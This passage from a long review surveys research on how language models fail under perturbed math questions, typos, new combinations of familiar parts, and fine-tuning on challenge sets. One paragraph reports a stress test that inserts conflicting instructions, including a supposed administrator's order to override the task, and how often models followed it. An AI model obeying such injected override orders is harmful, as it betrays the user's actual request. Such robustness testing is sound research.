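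Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop at the 5% level, before any correction for testing 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 results are inconclusive. With only 100 original questions, one lucky answer raises the starting score by a full point, and the test could easily miss a drop of a few points.

The new questions also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range. The share of numbers below a given cut-off differs between the two collections by up to 12 percentage points. To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that replacing 48 with 480 adds one to the total. When they included this total in the equation, the drop was no longer significant in four of the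 eight models. Larger numbers could also help explain why 21 of the original 25 models did worse on the new sets, since all of them faced the same slightly harder arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues do not count trouble with larger numbers as a failure of reasoning. Whether it counts as one is partly a matter of definition, but it is certainly a narrower fault than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed.

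The drop also depended on the prompt format. The original prompt contains eight worked examples with solutions that begin "Let's think step by step". Długosz and colleagues rewrote these solutions in plainer language, under headings such as "Given" and "To find", and as two styles of Python program. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the new formats. In Phi-2, it persisted with both prose formats but disappeared when Python did the arithmetic, which suggests that calculation was the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

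A drop in accuracy can disappear under a new format without the model becoming more robust. The new prose formats made Llama 3 8B much less accurate and caused it to leave many answers empty, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The re-evaluation also covers only older models with public weights, all under 30 billion parameters, and leaves out GPT-4o and the o1 models. It undermines the general claim that changing names and numbers exposes a lack of reasoning, but it does not address irrelevant clauses.

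### Irrelevant clauses and ambiguous questions

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post, describes a March 2026 rerun of the test with irrelevant clauses. Apple had not released its questions with these clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then lost about as much accuracy as models had in 2024, when GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses truly irrelevant. On those 117, the models lost at most two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

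One clause that passed the check said that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. A rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which might reasonably lead anyone to change the score.

The check has its own problems. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses when it did the sorting, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed about individual clauses. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either sorting, but a model that decides which clauses are ambiguous may also discard fair ones that confuse models. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points. The 2024 models did make some true errors, since the kiwi problem is hard to call ambiguous when a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Without Apple's questions, outsiders can't work out how many of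 the errors were true ones.

Ambiguity also affects tests without irrelevant clauses. In one of Kutakh's problems, a man has 40 cannolis, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The number of cannolis could be the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed two of 11 altered versions when it reasoned in words and nine of 11 when it wrote a program. Kutakh treats the extra failures as a weakness of writing programs, but the model may have read the sentence differently.

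### Rewording and renumbering on newer models

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, tested the effect of rewording alone. They took 130 high-school competition problems and had Claude and Gemini models rewrite each one four times, with a new story and new letters for the unknowns but the same numbers and answer. They checked the results by hand. Of the 34 models tested, the worst affected were two with about 1.5 billion weights, which lost 11.5 and 9.6 points of accuracy. Among the larger models, GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference equal to one problem in 130, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 0.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.5.

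Some of these losses may come from faulty rewrites. The paper's example turns a problem about dog walkers, who can hand dogs to each other, into one about book collectors. Alice owns first editions, Bob owns signed copies, and the problem compares how many each has. Bob then gives Alice some of his signed copies. The official solution adds them to her first editions and gets 5. On a literal reading, they are still signed copies, so her number of first editions does not change and the answer is 8.

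Barker and colleagues wrote a program to change the numbers in math problems. The program had GPT-OSS, a model with 120 billion weights, write a formula for each problem. The program then checked that the formula gave the known answer, chose new numbers, recalculated the answer, and edited the text. They used only problems that GPT-OSS had already solved and discarded any edit that failed automatic checks, which left 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems. On the edited problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%, which they report as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points.

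Those drops assume a starting score of 100%, which only GPT-OSS had, because the selection kept only problems it had solved. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885. If the 732 are typical of these, its true drop is at most 12 points. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of at most seven points. On MAWPS, a collection of shorter problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4% on the originals and 96.6% on the renumbered ones, because the selection had removed many of the problems it found hard. Even for GPT-OSS, a second run on the unedited problems would have been a fairer comparison, since a model may not solve the same problem every time.

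GPT-OSS lost only 1.2 points on MAWPS and none on MultiArith, another collection of simpler problems. Barker and colleagues think the longer, more varied wording of GSM8K makes reasoning less stable. But such wording also makes the problems harder to edit correctly, because a problem may mention a quantity twice and the program may change only one mention. They also warn that some apparent failures may be long answers that were cut off or that the scoring program could not read. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on Apple's hand-built templates, which suggests that changed numbers alone need not hurt a newer model much.

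### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words in each question, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the character next to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for normal text, wrong keys and swapped characters, in that order. GPT-5.4 appears twice, once with extended reasoning switched off and once with it set to high.

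| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | GPT-5.4, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 90 / 82 / 85 | 88 / 77 / 87 | 89 / 70 / 86 |
| Physical common sense | 92 / 78 / 92 | 95 / 79 / 88 | 91 / 83 / 90 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 84 / 78 / 83 | 83 / 77 / 86 | 86 / 63 / 78 |
| GSM8K | 85 / 81 / 67 | 97 / 93 / 82 | 96 / 87 / 73 |
| Average | 87.8 / 79.8 / 81.8 | 90.8 / 81.5 / 85.8 | 90.5 / 75.8 / 81.8 |

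Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points with extended reasoning and 9.3 without it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. This explanation is plausible, but each test used only 100 questions for these models, and the difference between 81.5% and 75.8% is about two standard errors. On the physical common sense test, extended reasoning made the drop smaller.

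Tokenization partly explains the errors. A common word usually has its own token, or a few familiar ones, but a misspelling such as "meltde" for "melted" breaks into unusual tokens. Filler words such as "um" lengthen the question but leave its other words intact, and they barely lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on normal text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with wrong-key typos and 56.9% with swapped characters.

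Broken-up words cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B on 100 GSM8K problems, simulated scanning errors broke up more words than swapped characters did, but they lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while the swaps lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues think the scanning errors left more familiar pieces. Swapping characters probably also lowers accuracy by changing the numbers in a problem. In four smaller models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap hit a numeral, compared with 33% when it did not. If 48 becomes 84, a model that correctly solves the altered problem gets 126, and the scorer marks it wrong.

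The table fits this explanation. In every column, swapped characters lowered scores less than wrong keys did on all three verbal tests, but more on GSM8K. The GSM8K drops for swapped characters may therefore reflect changed answers as well as brittleness. The losses from wrong keys on the verbal tests, between 6 and 23 points, are better evidence of a true weakness, although nobody measured how well people do on the same misspelt text.

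Correcting the spelling first did not reliably help. For Llama 3.1 8B, a spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on the yes/no questions, but it made the results with swapped characters worse. Asking the model to correct the text cut its accuracy on the yes/no questions with wrong-key typos from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

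### From harmless edits to impossible questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) compared seven kinds of edit on the same 100 problems that Apple had used. A language model wrote variants at five levels of severity, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673. Six kinds keep the original answer: paraphrases, typing noise, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question impossible to answer, so the model should refuse or point out the problem. None reorders the premises, a change that lowered accuracy by over 30% in a 2024 study that Golsefid cites.

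*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses only fixed, mechanical edits, because inserted information and model-written rewrites can make a question ambiguous. But according to Golsefid, these edits include ciphers and reversed text, which ordinary users rarely type.

Golsefid summarises each kind of edit with a weighted accuracy $\sum_i w_i c_i/\sum_i w_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w_i$ measures how much of the text the edit changed. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the originals and stayed above 96% on the first five kinds of edit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 94.3% and stayed above 91%. Among the weaker models, GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3% with irrelevant sentences and 64.8% with extra background, and Phi-4-mini fell from 72.3% to 47.2% with typing noise.

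o4-mini's 98.9% with typing noise looks very different from GPT-5.4's results on GSM8K. One reason may be that Golsefid's checks rejected any variant that changed the numbers.

All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a hint to use the wrong operation to a supposed administrator's order to override the task. Weighted accuracy was 87.1% for o4-mini, 74.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 56.1% for Phi-4-mini. Some of these errors may be reasonable responses, since Golsefid counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, even if the question ends with an instruction to do something else.

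How often the models identified a question as unanswerable depended on what was wrong with it. They did so 92% to 95% of the time when essential information was missing, 36% to 74% when the answer depended on something not yet knowable, and 33% to 67% when it depended on an invented person or thing. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and usually did the arithmetic anyway. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, flagged it 47% of the time.

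The exact figures are uncertain because the judge was GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that rarely pointed out impossible premises. The prompt also asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, though it did not stop the models from pointing out missing information. Wu and colleagues' results on impossible requests suggest that other models share this weakness, although they kept only requests that had made a model fail.

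## Failures on new combinations of familiar parts

To test compositional generalization, researchers keep certain combinations of words or operations out of the training data and then test the model on those combinations. People find such combinations easy. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, point out that anyone who learns the new verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice".

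Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, give a formal definition. An input consists of parts $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and the right answer has the form

$$f(c_1,\dots,c_K)=g\big(\phi_1(c_1),\dots,\phi_K(c_K)\big)$$

where $\phi_k$ turns part $k$ into its piece of the answer and $g$ puts the pieces together. The training and test sets have no input in common, but every value of every part in the test set also occurs somewhere in the training set. If the training set contains "run", "run twice" and "jump", the test set can contain "jump twice". A model that has learned $g$ and each $\phi_k$ will get it right.

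The training examples do not determine this answer, because a rule under which "twice" doubles every verb except "jump" fits them equally well. The same underspecification led 100 copies of BERT to score so differently on HANS. The test therefore measures whether a model learns the rule that people would choose.

### Commands, sentences and database questions

Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. A few rules determine the answers. If $[x]$ stands for the actions that $x$ calls for, then four of the rules are

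$$[\text{jump}]=\text{JUMP},\quad [\text{turn left}]=\text{LTURN},\quad [x\text{ twice}]=[x][x],\quad [x\text{ and }y]=[x][y]$$

Splitting "jump twice and turn left" at "and" gives [jump twice][turn left]. The rule for "twice" turns the first half into JUMP JUMP. The second half translates to LTURN, so the full translation is JUMP JUMP LTURN.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on these commands from scratch. When they divided the commands at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network scored 99.8%. They then removed every command containing "jump" from the training set except "jump" itself. The best network translated 1.2% of the removed commands correctly.

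The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in many contexts. It had seen JUMP only on its own. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised the score on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. So the networks could learn to recombine "jump", but they needed many examples where a person would need one. Even in the "turn left" experiment, the network in a typical run translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

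SCAN covers very little of English. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had models translate ordinary sentences into logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a list of statements: $x_1$ is a hedgehog, $x_4$ is the cake, and $x_2$ is an event in which $x_1$ eats $x_4$. The numbers are word positions, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples, with 21 deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test.

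Most of the gaps are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where the model has not seen it before. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, a 2022 paper, describes these cases as learning to fill fixed templates. In the other three, which Kim and Linzen call structural, the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned." The networks had some success with the lexical gaps but scored at or near zero on all three structural ones.

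Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, let an algorithm choose what to hold out. Their data set, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them, and the model translates each into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used. The algorithm then divided the questions so that each rule is about equally common in training and test, while the combinations of rules differ as much as possible. They measure the difference by

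$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of item $k$ in the training and test sets. $D$ is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For individual rules $\alpha$ is 0.5, and for combinations it is 0.1, which makes the measure depend mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all. Suppose a combination makes up 10% of the test set but only 1% of the training set. With $\alpha=0.1$ it still contributes 79% of what it would if the shares were equal, compared with 32% for $\alpha=0.5$. The final splits have a $D$ of about 0.7 for combinations and 0.02 for rules.

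The table gives the original scores, with those for the held-out combinations in the last two columns.

| Test | What the training set leaves out | Ordinary test | Recurrent networks | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | Longer commands with "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% | not tested |
| SCAN, length | Answers of more than 22 actions | 99.8% | 20.8% | not tested |
| SCAN, rule combinations | The test set's combinations, as far as possible | 99.9–100% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
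| COGS | 21 uses of words and structures | 96–99% | 16% and 32% | 35% |
| CFQ | The test set's combinations, as far as possible | 97–99% | 14.9% | 17.9% |

These scores are now dated. They come from small networks that had seen no text except the training examples, and the COGS Transformer had only 9.5 million weights. They still show that a network can score almost perfectly on an ordinary test and fail almost completely on new combinations.

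### Longer inputs are a separate problem

*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) distinguishes systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, from productivity, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. A model could have either ability without the other. Tests often measure both at once, because combining familiar parts usually makes a longer input.

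In SCAN's length test, part of the difficulty was ending the answer at the right point. The best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni forced its answers to have the right length. Its score still fell from 95.8% on answers of 24 actions to 22.8% on answers of 48. COGS includes nested sentences such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Its training set has up to two levels of nesting, and its test set has three to twelve. People can follow three to five levels, but the models Kim and Linzen tested failed almost completely even at those depths, and 90% of their errors were answers that ended too early.

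In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2022) found failures that length does not explain. They studied a Transformer that earlier researchers had trained to find integrals. It scored above 95% on its own tests when allowed ten candidate answers. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. The model correctly integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ but got $x^{209}+x^{764}$ wrong. When it could integrate each of two such powers alone, its first answer for their sum was wrong 85% of the time.

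That figure overstates the problem for more typical inputs. Welleck and colleagues also summed functions from the model's validation set, choosing short ones so that most sums would be no longer than the training problems. The model failed on 15% of sums of two functions, 44% of sums of three and 79% of sums of four.

### More layers or more varied data

Kim and Linzen suggested that Transformers lack a built-in preference for grammatical structure. Extra layers might make up for this, since each layer can build on the combinations that earlier layers formed. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with models of up to 374 million weights. Adding layers normally adds weights, so they made the deeper models narrower to keep the total constant. Deeper models did better on COGS, but the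 gains levelled off after four to six layers and came almost entirely from the lexical cases. Even the deepest of the largest models failed on the structural cases.

*ReCOGS* (2023) attributes low scores on COGS partly to incidental details of how the logical forms are written. In training, a phrase like "on the plate" never modifies a subject, so the model never has to attach one to a low-numbered word like $x_1$. Adding filler words such as "um" to the training sentences and moving some objects to the front of the sentence removes that regularity. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that these changes raised accuracy on subjects with such phrases from 0% to 20.5%.

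Moisio and colleagues think the larger cause is a lack of variety. COGS's training set has only three kinds of noun phrase: a name, a simple noun such as "a cat", and a noun with a phrase such as "on a mat". This gives a model little evidence that all noun phrases can go in the same places. Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, plurals and relative clauses to the training sentences, but never the structure in the test. This raised accuracy, which had been about 2%. Adding a similar amount of text with new words in the old structures made almost no difference, so the quantity of data did not explain the improvement.

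Another experiment separates this explanation from the one about word positions. Adding phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects raised accuracy from 0% to 32%, though results varied widely between runs. When the new phrases appeared only in subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. If word positions were the obstacle, the phrases in subjects should have been enough. The model also seems to need examples of the new phrases in the same grammatical role as the old ones to treat them as the same kind of thing.

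Some researchers consider the structural cases unfair because nothing in the training set shows that such subjects are possible. Moisio and colleagues reply that people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never met. They also cite a 2025 study in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the new subjects. That finding is hard to reconcile with Petty and colleagues' results, since their models were trained on 131 billion tokens of web text, which must include many subjects like "the cake on the table". One possible explanation is that a model that has learned the English structure may still be unable to write it in an unfamiliar notation.

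Responses to these failures include varied training data, reinforcement learning (as in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, 2026), meta-learning (practising on many small tasks with different rules), and breaking a problem into simpler ones.

### Multiplication in "Faith and Fate"

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied the same question in larger models, testing GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems with many steps. The problems were multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. They represented each solution as a computation graph, in which each value is a node with arrows leading to it from the values used to calculate it.

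For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so 3 is the last digit of the answer and 6 carries over. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The longest chain has four steps: multiply, carry, add, join. Larger numbers make the graph longer and wider.

Without examples or further training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero for larger numbers. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training set, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out working and when they trained it for much longer (one run cost $50,000). In the terms above, this is mainly a failure of productivity, because larger problems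 need the same operations more times.

Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match pieces of a problem to calculations they have memorized. One piece of evidence is that models often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the answer as a whole was wrong. They could do this without carrying out the full procedure, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues also looked for the steps of each test solution in the training data. Whole chains of steps leading to a value appeared there much more often for problems that the model solved than for those it failed. This correlation fits their explanation, but a model that had imperfectly learned the general procedure might also do best on the calculations it had practised most.

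Their error analysis has a similar weakness. They call an error local if a step is computed incorrectly from correct inputs, and propagated if it is computed correctly from incorrect inputs. Propagated errors were usually more common, which they interpret as a failure to plan and combine steps. But one early mistake makes many later values wrong, so a model that combined steps properly and occasionally made a mistake would also produce mostly propagated errors.

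### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that long problems defeat these models. In its simplest form, suppose a solution needs $n$ steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. The probability of a correct answer is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step solution is right $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of the time. Halving the error to 0.5% per step raises the success rate to $0.995^{100}\approx 61\%$ and doubles the length of problem that the model can solve half the time, from 69 steps to about 138.

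Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of all problems and has a 2% error rate per step on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the success rate over 100 steps is $0.5+0.5\times0.98^{100}\approx 57\%$. In general, if errors cluster in certain problems, the model solves more of the others.

The assumption that errors are final matters even more. For repeated steps, Dziri and colleagues allow a small chance of recovery. If a solution that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $c$ at each step, the probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is

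$$s_n=(1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

As the problem gets longer, the success rate settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, because a wrong value seldom leads to the right one by luck. Under that assumption, the limit is close to zero. But a model can also recover by checking its work. If it has a 20% chance per step of finding and repairing a mistake, and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the success rate settles at about 95%.

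Written reasoning makes such checks possible because the model can reread its earlier steps. Tools can help even more. A model that writes a short program to multiply two numbers has to get the program right, but the computer carries out the steps without error. Checking can also do harm, as it did for Wang-Lin and colleagues' bug-hunting models, and that harm raises $\varepsilon$ in the formula.

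Even the older models sometimes reached correct answers despite errors in their written working. For multiplication problems of one size that was missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized the products.

Current models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, many of which take far more than 100 dependent steps. They could hardly do so if they made errors on 1% of steps and could not recover. The argument about compounding errors still helps predict what happens when a model has one attempt and cannot check its work, but it does not show that Transformers cannot combine steps in general. Dziri and colleagues themselves recommend adding planning and repeated refinement.

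### What fits in a single pass

Writing out the steps also lets a Transformer perform more operations in sequence, each using the result of earlier ones. To produce one token, the model sends the text once through a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential operations per token does not grow with the length of the problem.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the text lists $n$ swaps of two cups. The obvious method is to follow the swaps in order, which takes $n$ dependent steps. Parts of the work can be done in parallel, but the number of dependent steps still seems to have to grow with $n$. Complexity theorists have shown that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true, such a Transformer cannot track the ball through arbitrarily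 many swaps.

A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap avoids this limit because it needs to work out only one swap at a time. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can run up to about $T\times L$ layers in sequence.

The limit applies as problems grow without bound. For any fixed number of swaps, a large enough network could give the answer in one pass, although training might not find the right weights. The limit also doesn't explain the failures on multiplication, since circuits of fixed depth can multiply. Dziri and colleagues note that all three of their tasks belong to a class that Transformers can express. The models they tested had not learned a general method, even though one exists.

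### Which training data permit recombination

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) compared small Transformers that give only the final answer with others that write out each intermediate result. Each model had to apply several functions in turn to a string of six letters. The models trained on some sequences of functions and were tested on sequences they had not seen.

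In one version, each of six functions replaces every letter with another according to its own random table. Models that answered directly scored 0% on new sequences of functions, even sequences of two, while models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect. But when Pruthi and colleagues padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, the direct models also became almost perfect.

They attribute this to what they call composition equivalence, meaning that two different sequences have the same overall effect. Applying table A, then nothing, then table B is the same as applying A, then B, then nothing. A model that has learned the overall effect of one sequence can answer the other without combining anything. More natural functions produce such overlaps by themselves. For "banana", keeping only the vowels and then taking the most common letter gives "a", and so does doing these steps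 in the opposite order.

To measure how much this matters, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences by their effects and varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. Direct models scored close to zero with no overlap and between 70% and 80% with complete overlap. The result depended on how strictly the researchers defined "no overlap". When they counted two sequences as equivalent only if their outputs matched at least 95% of the time, many partial equivalents remained in the supposedly separate training set, and the direct models scored 84%. Someone designing a test who checks only that the exact sequence is new could easily mistake such a score for evidence of recombination.

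Writing out the steps protected models from this problem but not from poor module coverage. Module coverage is the extent to which each function appears in training in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as in the test. If a function never comes first in training, a model may not recognize it there. As Pruthi and colleagues gradually increased the mismatch, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell. Models that wrote out the steps also did much worse on sequences whose lengths differed greatly from those in training. Poor coverage may also be why "jump" was so much harder than "turn left" in SCAN, since JUMP had occurred in only one context.

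Some evidence suggests that equivalence also matters outside artificial tasks. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding test that contains several programs for the same problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set included another program for the same problem, but hardly at all otherwise. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this. However, programs for the same problem can be similar in ways other than their overall effect, and the researchers could not control for these similarities as they had in the string task.

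For chatbots, it is harder still to know which combinations are new, because the pretraining text may include the supposedly unseen ones, as Xu and colleagues point out. They therefore show the model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them all. Each input is a four-letter string with two options for each letter, which gives 16 inputs. Each output is a grid of 16 cells, and each letter determines four of them. A program that treats the letters separately needs a table with 40 entries, compared with 320 for one that simply lists the examples.

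Programs written by OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 47 entries, close to the ideal, when each letter determined one row of the grid, but 318 when each letter determined four randomly placed cells. The programs were almost always correct in both cases, so testing their outputs alone would not have revealed the difference. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer models may well find the rule in the random grids too.

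## Retraining once on a set of known failures

The simplest version of the refinement loop stops after one round. A researcher collects inputs that a model gets wrong, trains the model on some of them and tests it on the rest. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used this procedure to find out why a particular challenge set is hard. The name compares the few training examples to the small dose of a pathogen in a vaccine. The method has four steps:

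1. Train a model on the original training set.
2. Test it on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
3. Fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, at most 1,000, and stop when its accuracy on held-back original examples no longer improves.
4. Retest it on both sets, using challenge examples that it has not seen.

If retraining closes the gap between the original and challenge scores without lowering the original score, the original training data probably lacked examples like those in the challenge set, and the model could learn from them once it had some. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the original score falls, something in the challenge set conflicts with the original task.

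Liu and colleagues saw all three outcomes when they tried the method on altered versions of MultiNLI. They used two networks older than BERT: ESIM, which is recurrent, and a decomposable attention network, which ignores word order.

| Change to the sentence pairs | Gap after fine-tuning | Original score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Nearly closed | Holds | Gap in the data |
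| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Nearly closed | Holds | Gap in the data |
| Misspelt words | Little change | Holds | Weakness of the model |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Holds | Weakness of the model |
| New pairs that require comparing numbers | Closed | Falls substantially | Conflict between the sets |

For the first two changes, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap. However, the same phrase appears in every example, so the network may have learned only to ignore that phrase, without becoming less sensitive to shared words or to negation in general.

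A diagnosis of model weakness is also uncertain, because 1,000 examples may be too few. ESIM's gap on the lengthened premises was initially only 2.5 points. The evidence on misspellings is stronger, because a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better.

### Why the original score sometimes falls

In the number test, a premise might give the weight of Tim's cement as 350 pounds, and the hypothesis might say that he has less than 750. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, which seems far too few to teach arithmetic. Liu and colleagues then found three rules that ignore the numbers and still label 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing:

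- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
- If only the premise does, answer "entailment".

A model that picks up such rules does well on the challenge set and worse on ordinary sentences, where the rules are false.

The same thing probably happened with Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD passages. Fine-tuning BiDAF, an older reading network, on 400 of them closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary passages by 7%. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a network can avoid it by never taking an answer from the last sentence.

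Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this explanation by shuffling the sentences in each passage. Their challenge set has 1,787 examples, 728 of which contain a misleading sentence. They fine-tuned a small ELECTRA model on 700 examples chosen at random from the set. Its F1 score on the whole set rose from 71.0 to 81.3 when the sentences were in their usual order, but only from 69.1 to 73.9 when they were shuffled. About half of the gain therefore depended on where the misleading sentence was.

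Chen and Tanrikulu got higher scores, 83.4 and 76.0, by choosing the 500 passages on which the model's answers had varied most during training. The model's final scores on other tests fell more with these passages than with random ones, although Chen and Tanrikulu say their method does less damage elsewhere. On ordinary SQuAD, the score fell from 86.3 to 83.6 with the chosen passages and to 84.2 with the random ones. On TriviaQA, a separate collection of trivia questions, it fell from 49.8 to 46.9 and 48.0, respectively. The challenge scores may also be too high, because the test apparently covered all 1,787 examples, including those used for training.

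In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) studied a version of NLI where the premise is a table from Wikipedia. One table says that an album came out on 29 March 1979. This contradicts the statement that it came out at the end of 1979, but changing "end" to "start" makes the statement true. They built one challenge set by editing statements and another by editing tables. When they fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 edited examples, its scores on the original data fell.

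After retraining on 100 edited statements, accuracy on unseen statements whose edits changed the label rose from 51.5% to 57.9%. Accuracy fell from 74.9% to 67.4% on the ordinary test set, from 65.6% to 62.2% on a set with deliberately misleading wording, and from 64.9% to 58.5% on tables about new topics. Retraining on edited tables had a similar effect. Accuracy on unseen tables whose edits changed the label rose from 44.0% to 50.4%, while accuracy on the three original test sets fell by 1.7 to 5.3 points.

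Some of this damage may have come from the lack of neutral examples in the fine-tuning data. The researchers edited only pairs labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", so fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer "neutral" less often. After training on edited statements, the model's accuracy on unedited entailment and contradiction pairs fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, which suggests that most of the loss was on neutral pairs. But after training on edited tables, accuracy on unedited entailment and contradiction pairs fell from 72.0% to 66.1%, so the missing label cannot explain all of the damage. Liu and colleagues had warned about missing labels and left out an antonym test in which every answer was "contradiction".

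### How far HANS-like training examples help

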